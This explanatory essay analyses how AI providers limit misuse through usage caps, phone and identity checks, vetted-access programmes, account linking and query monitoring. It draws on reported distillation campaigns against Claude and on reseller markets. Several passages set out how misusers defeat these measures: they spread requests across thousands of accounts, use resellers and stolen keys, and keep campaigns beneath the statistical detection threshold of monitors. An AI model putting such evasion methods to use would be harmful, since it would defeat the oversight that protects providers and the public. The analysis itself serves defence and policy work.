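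An obstacle of that kind works only until the operators adapt. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported "quite some success" with Anubis on his own site but expected scrapers to start solving the puzzles once enough websites used them. According to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, Anubis had already stopped working well at Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, where scrapers learned to get past it and the site slowed badly. An AI provider that adds an unfamiliar step might see the same pattern, so a drop in misuse during the first months is weak evidence that the step will keep working.

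### CAPTCHAs and the price of human work

A CAPTCHA charges the visitor in human effort. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper about verifying AI agents on the web, describes CAPTCHAs as tasks that are easy for people and difficult for contemporary programs. An attacker can pay people to solve them, or use a program that is good enough to solve some of them. If a person charges w per solution, and a program costs a per try and succeeds with probability s, each solved CAPTCHA costs the attacker

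c = min(w, a/s)

Suppose people charge 0.2 cents to solve a CAPTCHA, while a program costs 0.02 cents per try and succeeds one time in four, or 0.08 cents per solution. If every email required a CAPTCHA, the mortgage spammer above, who breaks even at 0.15 cents, would give up if only people could solve them but would carry on with the program. These prices are invented, but the formula shows that progress in AI weakens CAPTCHAs in two ways. Cheaper models lower the cost per try, a, and better models raise the success rate, s. A website can respond with harder tasks, but only until honest visitors start to fail.

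The attacker's cost per message also depends on how often the CAPTCHA appears. If a website asks for one only at sign-up, and each account then sends 100 messages, a 0.2-cent solution adds 0.002 cents to each message. The cost of any other check that an AI provider makes once per account is also spread across that account's messages.

### Why limits on password guesses work

Limits on password guessing are a much clearer success. Suppose a password is eight random lowercase letters, and the website locks the account after 10 wrong guesses until the owner proves who they are. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, so an attacker has about one chance in 21 billion of guessing the right one before the account locks.

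An attacker who steals the website's password file has much better odds. A well-run website stores a hash of each password, not the password itself, so the attacker hashes one guess after another and looks for a match. Nobody can count or stop these guesses. At the speed Ormandy measured on a free computer, trying all 209 billion possible passwords takes about 28 hours, assuming the website applied an ordinary fast hash once.

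Websites can slow this down with a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, the same search takes about 660 years on one computer but only eight months on a thousand. A slow hash works much like proof of work and is similarly weak against an attacker with many stolen machines. The limit on sign-in attempts doesn't have this weakness, because more computers don't give the attacker more guesses.

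The sign-in limit works because the website controls the only way to test a guess. The limit also applies to the target's account, so an attacker who opens a thousand new accounts gets no extra guesses at the victim's password. Honest users hardly notice it. Someone who has forgotten a password may need five tries, while finding a random one takes about 104 billion on average. Dishonest use therefore takes about 20 billion times as many attempts as honest use, compared with the factor of 4 or 8 that Laurie and Clayton found for email.

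Limiting login attempts on each account gives much weaker protection to common passwords. An attacker can try one popular password on each of a million accounts without reaching the limit on any of them, so websites also need to watch for failures across accounts. A limit doesn't help when the attacker already knows the password from a leak elsewhere, since one attempt is enough. It also lets anyone lock the owner out by guessing wrong on purpose.

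Usage caps on AI models have few of these advantages. A cap applies to the misuser's account, so they can get a new allowance by opening another account. The provider usually can't tell who the victim will be. Misusers can also avoid the provider altogether by using an open-weight model, which gives them unlimited private attempts, much as a stolen password file does. And they don't always need more usage than honest customers, as the comparison between mass fraud and a programmer's agent showed.

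A provider could still set a limit like the one on password attempts when it can see the target. For example, it could cap the total number of times its agents try to sign in to one outside website across all its customers. Opening more accounts with that provider wouldn't raise the limit.

### Counting phone numbers on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, too, controls the only route to its list of users, but for a long time it failed to limit how much of the list one person could collect. The app can check the phone numbers in a new user's address book to show which contacts use WhatsApp. A stranger can use the same check to find out whether any number belongs to a user. Each answer is harmless to most people, but a large collection of active numbers is useful for spam and fraudulent calls.

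An earlier study checked 50.5 million American phone numbers in 34 days, or about 60,000 an hour. When Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tried something similar from the University of Vienna for *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, they expected WhatsApp to block them quickly. They used one server and five accounts, and made no effort to hide. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, and five sessions together checked more than 100 million an hour.

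The team then listed 63 billion plausible mobile numbers in 245 countries. Checking them all would have taken about 116 years at the earlier study's pace, but it took the team about 500 hours, spread over several months from December 2024. They found 3.5 billion accounts and collected profile pictures and "about" texts where users had made them public. They deleted the data before publishing the paper.

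WhatsApp's operators seem not to have noticed when Gegenhuber and colleagues sent billions of requests from a university server. The researchers had told Meta in September 2024 that some of WhatsApp's interfaces had little or no rate limiting. They reported the specific danger to phone numbers in March 2025, and in April they told Meta that they had collected numbers on a large scale. Meta closed that report as "not applicable". Its engineers began working with the team only after the researchers sent a draft and a publication date in August. WhatsApp later said that the researchers had exceeded its "intended limits", and a University of Vienna statement quotes a WhatsApp vice president as saying the company had found no evidence of malicious use. This is only mildly reassuring, since the company had also failed to react to the researchers' own requests.

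WhatsApp's fix was to estimate how many different accounts each user has asked about since joining, and to limit that total. A strict limit on requests would interrupt normal conversations, because an ordinary user's app may ask about the same few hundred contacts again and again. WhatsApp also feeds the estimate into machine-learning models that try to detect scrapers and apply tighter limits to them. Gegenhuber and colleagues retested the system and confirmed that the measures were working by early October 2025.

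WhatsApp's count of distinct phone numbers works well because honest people know a limited number of others, while a scraper needs billions of new numbers. An AI provider might similarly count distinct questions to guard against distillation, which requires answers to a great many of them. A programmer's agent may use as many tokens as a distiller, but it spends many of them rereading the same files. This count would be less reliable than WhatsApp's because it is harder to tell whether two questions are distinct than whether two phone numbers are, and a distiller's questions may resemble those of a company with thousands of customers.

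WhatsApp has not published its lifetime limit. If the limit were 50,000 numbers per account (an invented figure), checking 63 billion would take 1.26 million accounts. The cost of the attack would then depend mainly on the price of a fake account.

### How quickly does a price barrier erode?

Attackers already pay for each attempt, because AI providers charge by the token. The charge is small compared with what a serious attack could bring in. In AISI's tests, a median successful attack on a simulated company network cost $168. If a real attempt cost the same and a success brought in $100,000, it would be worth trying even if only one attempt in 595 worked. Token prices can deter only misuse with a low expected gain, and they deter less of it each year.

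*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

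If a task costs C today and the price falls 13-fold a year, its cost after t years is

C × 13^(−t)

Suppose AI-written text adds one cent to the cost of each spam email. This would stop the mortgage spammer, who breaks even at 0.15 cents per email. But the cost of AI-written text halves about every three months, so it would fall below that break-even point in about nine months.

The decline slows over time. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different measure, an index of posted prices for thousands of models, adjusted for quality, and finds a much slower decline. That index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. The next table applies these rates to the $168 attack only as an illustration, because neither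 source measured the cost of hacking.

| Rate of decline | Cost now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $168 | $13 | $1 |
| 4.7-fold a year | $168 | $36 | $8 |
| 0.73 log points a year | $168 | $81 | $39 |

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. That matters to customers who always buy the latest model, but a misuser who only needs text as convincing as last year's can use the cheapest model that produces it. Epoch AI's measurements are closer to that second case. Attackers may need stronger models as their targets' defences improve, so the cost of breaking into a company could fall more slowly than the cost of writing spam.

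A provider could try to keep the price of each attempt constant by adding a surcharge as the underlying cost falls. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, the surcharge would have to make up 92% of the price after one year and more than 99% after two. Honest customers would pay it too, and many would leave for a cheaper competitor.

A flat fee, such as the subscription that xAI required for Grok's image tools, does not fall automatically with the price of tokens, but it deters attackers less if providers offer more use for the same money. A $20 subscription that covers 2,000 messages costs one cent a message. If the provider raises the allowance 13-fold as its own costs fall, each message costs less than 0.08 cents, and the mortgage spammer can make a profit again.

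## How cheaply can many accounts defeat a cap?

Someone who reaches a usage cap can often get a fresh allowance by opening another account. How well the cap works therefore depends on what an account costs and how long it lasts before the provider closes it.

### Why one party can pose as many

The problem is older than AI models. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied networks of computers that belong to strangers. A user of such a network might store copies of a file on five other computers, so that the file survives if some of them fail or cheat. But the user sees only five names, so one computer could pose as all five and keep a single copy. Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can pose as several except under conditions that no large network could meet.

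A network without such an authority could test newcomers, for example with a puzzle that takes all the computing power of a modest computer. An attacker with ρ times as much power can then pass as ρ newcomers (rounded down), so a machine 50 times as fast can pass as 50 people. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzle under one name after another, as often as they like.

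Existing members could also vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who already controls q identities can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one modest computer can present a different name to each group of q members and get each name vouched for. In a network of 1,000 honest members that requires 10 to vouch, the attacker can gain 100 identities this way.

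An AI provider is a central authority in that it decides which accounts exist. But it doesn't know who is behind them, so it relies on phone networks, card companies and governments to tell people apart. Douceur warned that a system that depends on an outside party in this way can fail when that party changes something for unrelated reasons. A phone check, for instance, works only while phone numbers are hard to get in bulk.

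Providers also check new accounts one at a time, the condition under which Douceur's attacker can reuse a single resource without limit. The same phone or face may verify many accounts unless the provider notices the repetition. But a fee for each account limits how many an attacker can open, because money spent on one account can't be spent on another.

### From a cap to a price

If the provider allows c requests a day on each account, a person with k accounts can send kc a day. Someone who wants 30 requests a day and faces a cap of 10 needs three accounts. In the earlier example of a 600-request project, that cap reduced the share of misusers who finished from 51% to 13.5%. If each misuser has three accounts and opening them takes no time, the share returns to 51%.

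Suppose an account costs A dollars and lasts L days before a ban. It then allows cL requests, so each permitted request costs

A / (cL)

If an account costs $5, allows 10 requests a day and lasts five days, each request costs 10 cents. The 600-request project would use up 12 accounts and cost $60. Using many accounts thus turns a cap into a price per request, so the break-even test for attackers applies here as it does to any other measure that raises their costs. A price of 10 cents would stop the mortgage spammer of the previous section, who breaks even at 0.15 cents per email. But 10 requests a day is an extremely strict cap. If the provider allows 1,000, the price falls to 0.1 cents and, leaving aside other costs, the spammer can carry on.

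According to the formula, halving the cap doubles the cost of each request, which is true when bans depend on time, as when staff review every account once a week. If bans depend on use, the cap doesn't affect this cost. Suppose each request has a probability q of triggering a ban. An account then yields 1/q requests on average, so if an account costs A dollars, each request costs Aq dollars. With a $5 account and q = 1%, that is 5 cents. A stricter cap only makes each account last longer, and the misuser can make up for the slower rate by running more accounts at once.

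### The price of a phone check

Many websites verify new users by texting a code to their phone. Vendors get around this by receiving the codes on banks of SIM cards or virtual numbers and selling them to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Dek and Roozenbeek of Cambridge, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

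The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They build the index from four vendors at a time and keep others in reserve. For each platform and country, a program collects the price and the number of verifications for sale. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that the average gives more weight to prices at which more verifications are available. If vendors offer 900 verifications at 10 cents and 100 at $1, the weighted average is 19 cents, while the simple average of the two prices is 55 cents. These are asking prices, and the index doesn't record how many verifications people buy.

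The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

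The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to photo ID rules and expensive SIM cards. These prices protect a platform only if it requires a local number. Otherwise, a misuser can buy a number from the cheapest country the platform accepts.

The price of verifying a fake account also varies by platform. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reported that a US phone number for this purpose cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Roozenbeek suggested that stricter vetting by messaging apps might explain their higher prices.

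A purchase doesn't always produce a working account. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Dek said much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, whereas a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If a buyer pays 26 cents per attempt and gets no refund for failures, a working account costs $1.24 on average at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%. An account that passes the phone check can still be banned later, since WhatsApp told Reuters that it also looks at technical and behavioural signals.

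The index covers OpenAI, but neither the methodology nor the university's announcement gives a price for it. The price may be low. Dek explained that a single SIM can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular ones such as Facebook and Telegram and make extra profit on the rest. An AI company that adds a phone check may therefore face vendors who have already paid for the SIM cards.

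Prices rise slightly with demand. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so a campaign that wants to look local has to buy local numbers, while on Facebook it can use an account registered anywhere. The researchers think influence operations caused the increases, though price data can't identify the buyers. AI accounts are like Facebook accounts in that only the provider sees the phone number. Even a 15% rise would bring a 26-cent price to just 30 cents.

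If a phone check costs 26 cents, the cap is 1,000 requests a day and an account lasts five days, the check adds about 0.005 cents to the cost of each request. A cap therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of large-scale misuse unless opening an account requires something more expensive than a phone number.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies.

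The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

The companies probably needed thousands of accounts mainly because they expected to lose them. Usage limits alone can't easily explain the number. One account could send 670 requests in about ten seconds under the request limit Anthropic now sets for its lowest standard tier. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap would also cover those requests if each exchange cost less than about 75 cents. New accounts may start with lower limits, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its traffic partly to increase throughput, but also to improve reliability and avoid detection.

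The index has no published price for Claude, but at its US average, phone checks for 24,000 accounts would cost $6,240, or 0.04 cents per exchange. If only 21% of attempts succeeded and vendors charged for failures, the total would be about $30,000. Neither figure includes the email addresses, payment cards and network connections behind each account, the staff who managed them, or any accounts that Anthropic closed before linking them to a campaign. Both also exclude the charge for using Claude, which was probably much larger. At a hypothetical average of one cent per exchange, it would be $160,000. Operators who used stolen cards would have avoided that charge.

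### Campaigns later in 2026

The practice continued after the February disclosure. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers about a campaign in which operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), raised Alibaba's total to over 151 million exchanges between May and July and described campaigns by several other companies. The last column of the table assumes that every account was active throughout, so the true daily rates for active accounts were probably higher.

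| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |

Most of these rates would be normal for a programmer with a coding agent. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds. A cap of 10 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to use 300,000 accounts that day instead of 3,500. Phone verification for 300,000 accounts would cost $78,000 at the average US price, which a company of Alibaba's size could afford. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors keep millions of US and UK verifications in stock. Running 300,000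 accounts without detection would be harder, but a cap that strict would also drive away most programmers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests therefore came from real people with varied tasks, so they would be harder to distinguish from normal use than a repeated prompt.

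All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies name six companies and say they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A cap at a single provider does little to stop an operation that can spread its requests across four.

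Fraudsters can use the same methods. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played invented people on the apps, while the studio told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or 169,000 a day. The studio got its access through resellers and many throwaway accounts. If the provider had capped each account at 1,000 messages a day and closed it after five days, the phone checks would have cost the studio about $123 over the two weeks.

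### Resold and stolen access

A misuser can buy access to other people's accounts instead of opening any. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market of "transfer stations", which forward customers' requests to Claude from servers outside China. Customers include students, programmers and companies as well as AI laboratories. They typically pay one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and prices are 70–90% below Anthropic's.

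Resellers can charge so little partly because some of their supply is free or shared. They collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, split a $200 subscription among several users, and resell other people's unused allowances. If a phone check costs 26 cents and brings $5 of use, each extra account makes the reseller $4.74 before other expenses, so the account's price in the earlier formula is negative. A provider could remove this incentive by withholding the credit until it has verified the customer.

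Some accounts in the market are also paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Selling records of customers' conversations may provide further income. Qian reported in May that Chinese developers claimed this trade existed, but that nobody had verified it. In September, Anthropic gave the claim some support when it reported that the AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Buyers of training data may therefore help fund the cheap access that fraudsters use.

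A misuser can therefore pay less by evading the cap than by obeying it. The median attack on AISI's simulated network costs $168 at official prices, but would cost between $17 and $50 at the discounts Qian reports. The buyer may not get the advertised model, though. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one. The reseller can also read everything the customer sends, which might worry a fraudster because the reseller could keep the evidence and use it for blackmail.

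Resale also undermines the assumption that each account has one user. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them drafted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A cap on that account would have limited the customers' combined use, but the person with the most worrying project needed only a small part of that use.

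An attacker with a stolen API key gets an established customer's usage allowance, and the customer pays the bill. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys while breaking into companies and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A new account might have drawn attention sooner or started with a lower limit. A spending cap helps here by limiting both what the thief can do with the key and what the owner loses. If a customer who normally spends $200 a month set a cap of $300, the thief would get at most $300 of use before needing another key. Large companies need much higher caps, which makes their keys more valuable to steal.

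### Do thousands of accounts cost more than their price?

A cap might still be useful if it forces misusers to run an operation that is expensive and easy to notice. An operation with thousands of accounts needs many payment methods and network addresses, and staff or software to manage them all. Mistakes can link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Anthropic also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

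The more accounts someone runs, the more likely it is that one will reveal the operation. If each account independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the overall chance is 0.3% with three accounts, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 24,000. A cap is therefore far more likely to expose a distiller who needs thousands of accounts than a person who needs three to make 30 requests a day instead of 10. In practice, the risks aren't independent. An operator who pays for every account with the same card exposes them all at once, while a careful one may avoid such links altogether.

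Detecting the accounts must also cause the misuser a loss. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Phone checks for 5,000 new accounts would cost about $1,300, and Qian reports that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one reseller's investment served several customers. Resellers weaken the argument that cost deters misuse, because a misuser who buys from one pays only a small share of the cost of running thousands of accounts, and the other customers' requests help hide the misuser's.

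The published cases don't show how often the extra traces lead to detection, because they include only operations that Anthropic found. Even those operations had usually collected many exchanges before they were found. Companies obtained the 16 million exchanges in the February report and the 151 million later attributed to Alibaba despite the traces they left. The increase suggests that neither the expense nor the publicity deterred large AI companies, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

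Uren expects the resale market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, because it is so lucrative. That is plausible for AI companies and commercial fraudsters, who have a budget or can recover their costs. It is less plausible for someone acting on a whim, who would have to find a reseller, trust them with money and reveal the request to a stranger. The trouble of getting a second account may deter that person much more than its price of 26 cents.

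## Can a provider enforce one limit across many accounts?

A second account is so easy to get that a limit on each account barely restricts someone who wants to exceed it. A provider can instead tie the limit to something harder to duplicate, such as a passport or a registered company. It can also work out which accounts belong to the same operation and make them share one allowance.

### Phones, cards, passports and companies

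In the earlier example, a cap of 1,000 requests a day on accounts that last five days allows 5,000 requests per account. A second identity would have to cost $7.50 to stop the mortgage spammer, who breaks even at 0.15 cents per email. That is about 29 times the average price of a US phone check. It would have to cost $50 to add a full cent to each request.

OpenAI requires phone verification before a customer creates a first API key, but usually not for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* OpenAI refuses landlines and internet-based numbers because they are linked to fraud. This blocks many cheap virtual numbers, but also honest people without a mobile phone. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* sets a limit of three verifications per number, so one SIM card can still verify three accounts, each with its own allowance.

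Payment cards are harder to get in bulk because banks usually check the holder's identity. But the provider mostly learns that a charge went through, and charges to a stolen card also go through until the owner notices. Requiring a card excludes people without bank accounts and gives the provider users' billing details.

A provider can tie the limit to a person by checking an identity document. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each individual may verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the original physical document and may ask for a selfie. They refuse photocopies and digital licences, which prevents people from verifying with only a stolen scan but also excludes those whose only ID is on a phone. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries.

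The data is also more sensitive, because customers cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Anthropic leaves the ID images and selfies with Persona, an outside verification company, and can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

A misuser can pay someone to pass the identity check with a real passport and hand over the account. If this cost $20 per account (an invented price), each request would cost an extra 0.4 cents, enough to stop the mortgage spammer. For the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report on distillation, the total would be $480,000, which a large AI company could pay. Time matters too, so Clymer and colleagues would have a red team measure how long it takes to get around identity checks.

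OpenAI may check an organisation's legal name, address and registration or tax number against official records. A shell company, which is registered but does no real business, would match those records, so a false identity may require little more than the registration fee and some paperwork. An informal group of researchers has no such records to match. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes.

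### Vetted access for sensitive work

Providers also restrict work that could help attackers, regardless of how much a customer uses the model. They apply the strictest safeguards to ordinary customers and relax them for people or organisations they have vetted. Opening more ordinary accounts doesn't get around this, because every one of them faces the same refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that used requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with the lower level of vetted access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model reserved for the higher level, completed 95.0%.

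OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. The other two large programmes are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Programme and level | Who can join | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of genuine testing work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
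| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations | Check of security and ethics record, tracking of employees' use |

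A false identity is much harder to establish here because some of the evidence takes time to build. A small security-testing firm without well-known credentials can join Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been registered for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers and a recent test report, client reference or contract. Someone intent on misuse could avoid the wait by breaking into an approved firm or working for one.

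Providers set several conditions meant to limit theft and resale. Anthropic's members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and its higher levels already require them to turn off API keys in the developer console. OpenAI's individual members need a security key whose secret can't be copied to another device, and OpenAI bans all resale and sharing with outside customers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

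Anthropic also offers security products that use a powerful model in the background. Customers receive a patch or an alert but can't prompt the model, which lowers the risk of misuse, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Someone who stole a customer's account would get the same patches and alerts but couldn't ask the model for help with an attack.

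Vetting excludes some legitimate users. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher levels at OpenAI or Anthropic, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also apologised for a fault in its process, after which it removed some individuals' access and told them to reapply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Members also give up some privacy, since Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data to watch for misuse.

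The published results are mostly membership figures. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports more than 650 partners in Google's programme. Neither announcement estimates how much misuse the vetting prevented or how often approved members misused their access.

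### Finding accounts that belong together

Identity checks at sign-up miss accounts that someone has rented, stolen or opened with false papers. Providers can still link such accounts by what they have in common, such as the servers that carry their traffic, or the payment methods and synchronised requests that connected DeepSeek's accounts.

The content of requests can also reveal a coordinated operation. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. One customer might send it for ordinary reasons, but a common operator is much more likely when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Timing can be a clue as well. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, though many honest customers also try new models on the first day.

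A shared payment card is much stronger evidence that two accounts belong to the same customer than a shared network address, because unrelated customers rarely use the same card but often share an address. Errors also spread if a provider links accounts in chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, the provider may group all three even though A and C are unrelated.

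If an operator has 1,000 accounts and the provider links 95% of them under a single allowance, the operator still has 51 allowances, one for the linked group and 50 for the accounts the provider missed. To get back to 1,000 allowances, the operator would need about 20,000 accounts. In the example above, that would raise the cost of phone checks from 0.005 cents to about 0.1 cents per request. The mortgage spammer could therefore still make a profit despite very good linking, if phone checks were the only expense.

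### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still flag mostly honest accounts if misusers are rare. Let π be the share of accounts that are abusive, d the chance that the test flags an abusive account, and f the chance that it flags an honest one. The share of flagged accounts that are abusive is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider has 10 million accounts, that one in 1,000 is abusive, and that its test catches 90% of the abusive ones.

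| False-positive rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |

With a 1% error rate, banning every flagged account would punish 11 honest customers for each misuser. The provider could run a second test on the flagged accounts before banning any. If that test also caught 90% of misusers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, 8,100 abusive accounts and 999 honest ones would still be flagged. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Both might flag a company that runs an unusual but legitimate project from 50 accounts.

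The right response to a flag depends on how reliable the flag is. An 8% chance of abuse might justify a tighter cap or a request for identification, since an honest customer can recover from either. It would hardly justify a permanent ban.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone seeking a remote job under a false identity, who might ask for a cover letter as millions of honest applicants do. Most monitors judge each conversation separately, so they have no basis for flagging this request. The paper argues for "stateful" monitoring, which takes earlier requests and other conversations into account. It also argues that tests of such monitors need difficult tasks, because a misuser who could do the task with a weak model gains nothing from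 the protected one.

Stateful monitoring depends on knowing which requests belong together, and an attacker can hide this by spreading requests across many accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines what happens when the provider can't link accounts reliably. The provider may miss an attack if it fails to group related requests, or mistake honest requests for parts of an attack if it groups unrelated ones.

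The paper concludes that success depends mainly on how honest people behave. If honest users' requests for the same capabilities recur in familiar groups, a new grouping stands out, and the provider can block it with little effect on other users. If honest requests also keep arriving in new groups, misuse looks like honest use, and stronger protection always means more false blocks. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 91 tasks, 365 requests for the operations involved and 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations. The dataset has about 31 harmless requests for each one tied to a task, and the ratio on a real service would probably be far higher.

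Distillation is easier to detect because it needs many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for shifts in what people ask about across all accounts combined. It caught campaigns that resembled a training dataset in 86–100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none, although the researchers tested those on different weeks of data.

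A simple disguise defeated the first version of the monitor, but the researchers found a way to counter it. Other campaigns still escaped detection, but they improved the copied model at most 42% as much as the dataset-like campaign did. Monitoring can therefore reduce the value of distillation even when it fails to catch the distiller. Its main weakness is that it detects coordination rather than intent, so a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller.

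The paper also proves that no such monitor can detect a campaign whose requests follow the same pattern as honest traffic. For campaigns that differ slightly, it derives a "square-root law", which a simple count can illustrate. Suppose a provider receives n requests a week and a share s of them concern some topic. If the requests are independent, the weekly number on that topic varies by about

√(ns(1 − s))

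With a million requests and s = 1%, the provider expects 10,000 and typically sees about 100 more or fewer. A campaign that adds 100 requests is hard to distinguish from that variation, while one that adds 1,000 stands out. If the service grows to 100 million requests, the variation rises to about 1,000, so the larger campaign also becomes hard to detect. The amount of distillation that can go unnoticed therefore grows tenfold when traffic grows a hundredfold. If those 1,000 requests are spread over 1,000 accounts, each account sends only one, which explains why monitoring single accounts reveals so little.

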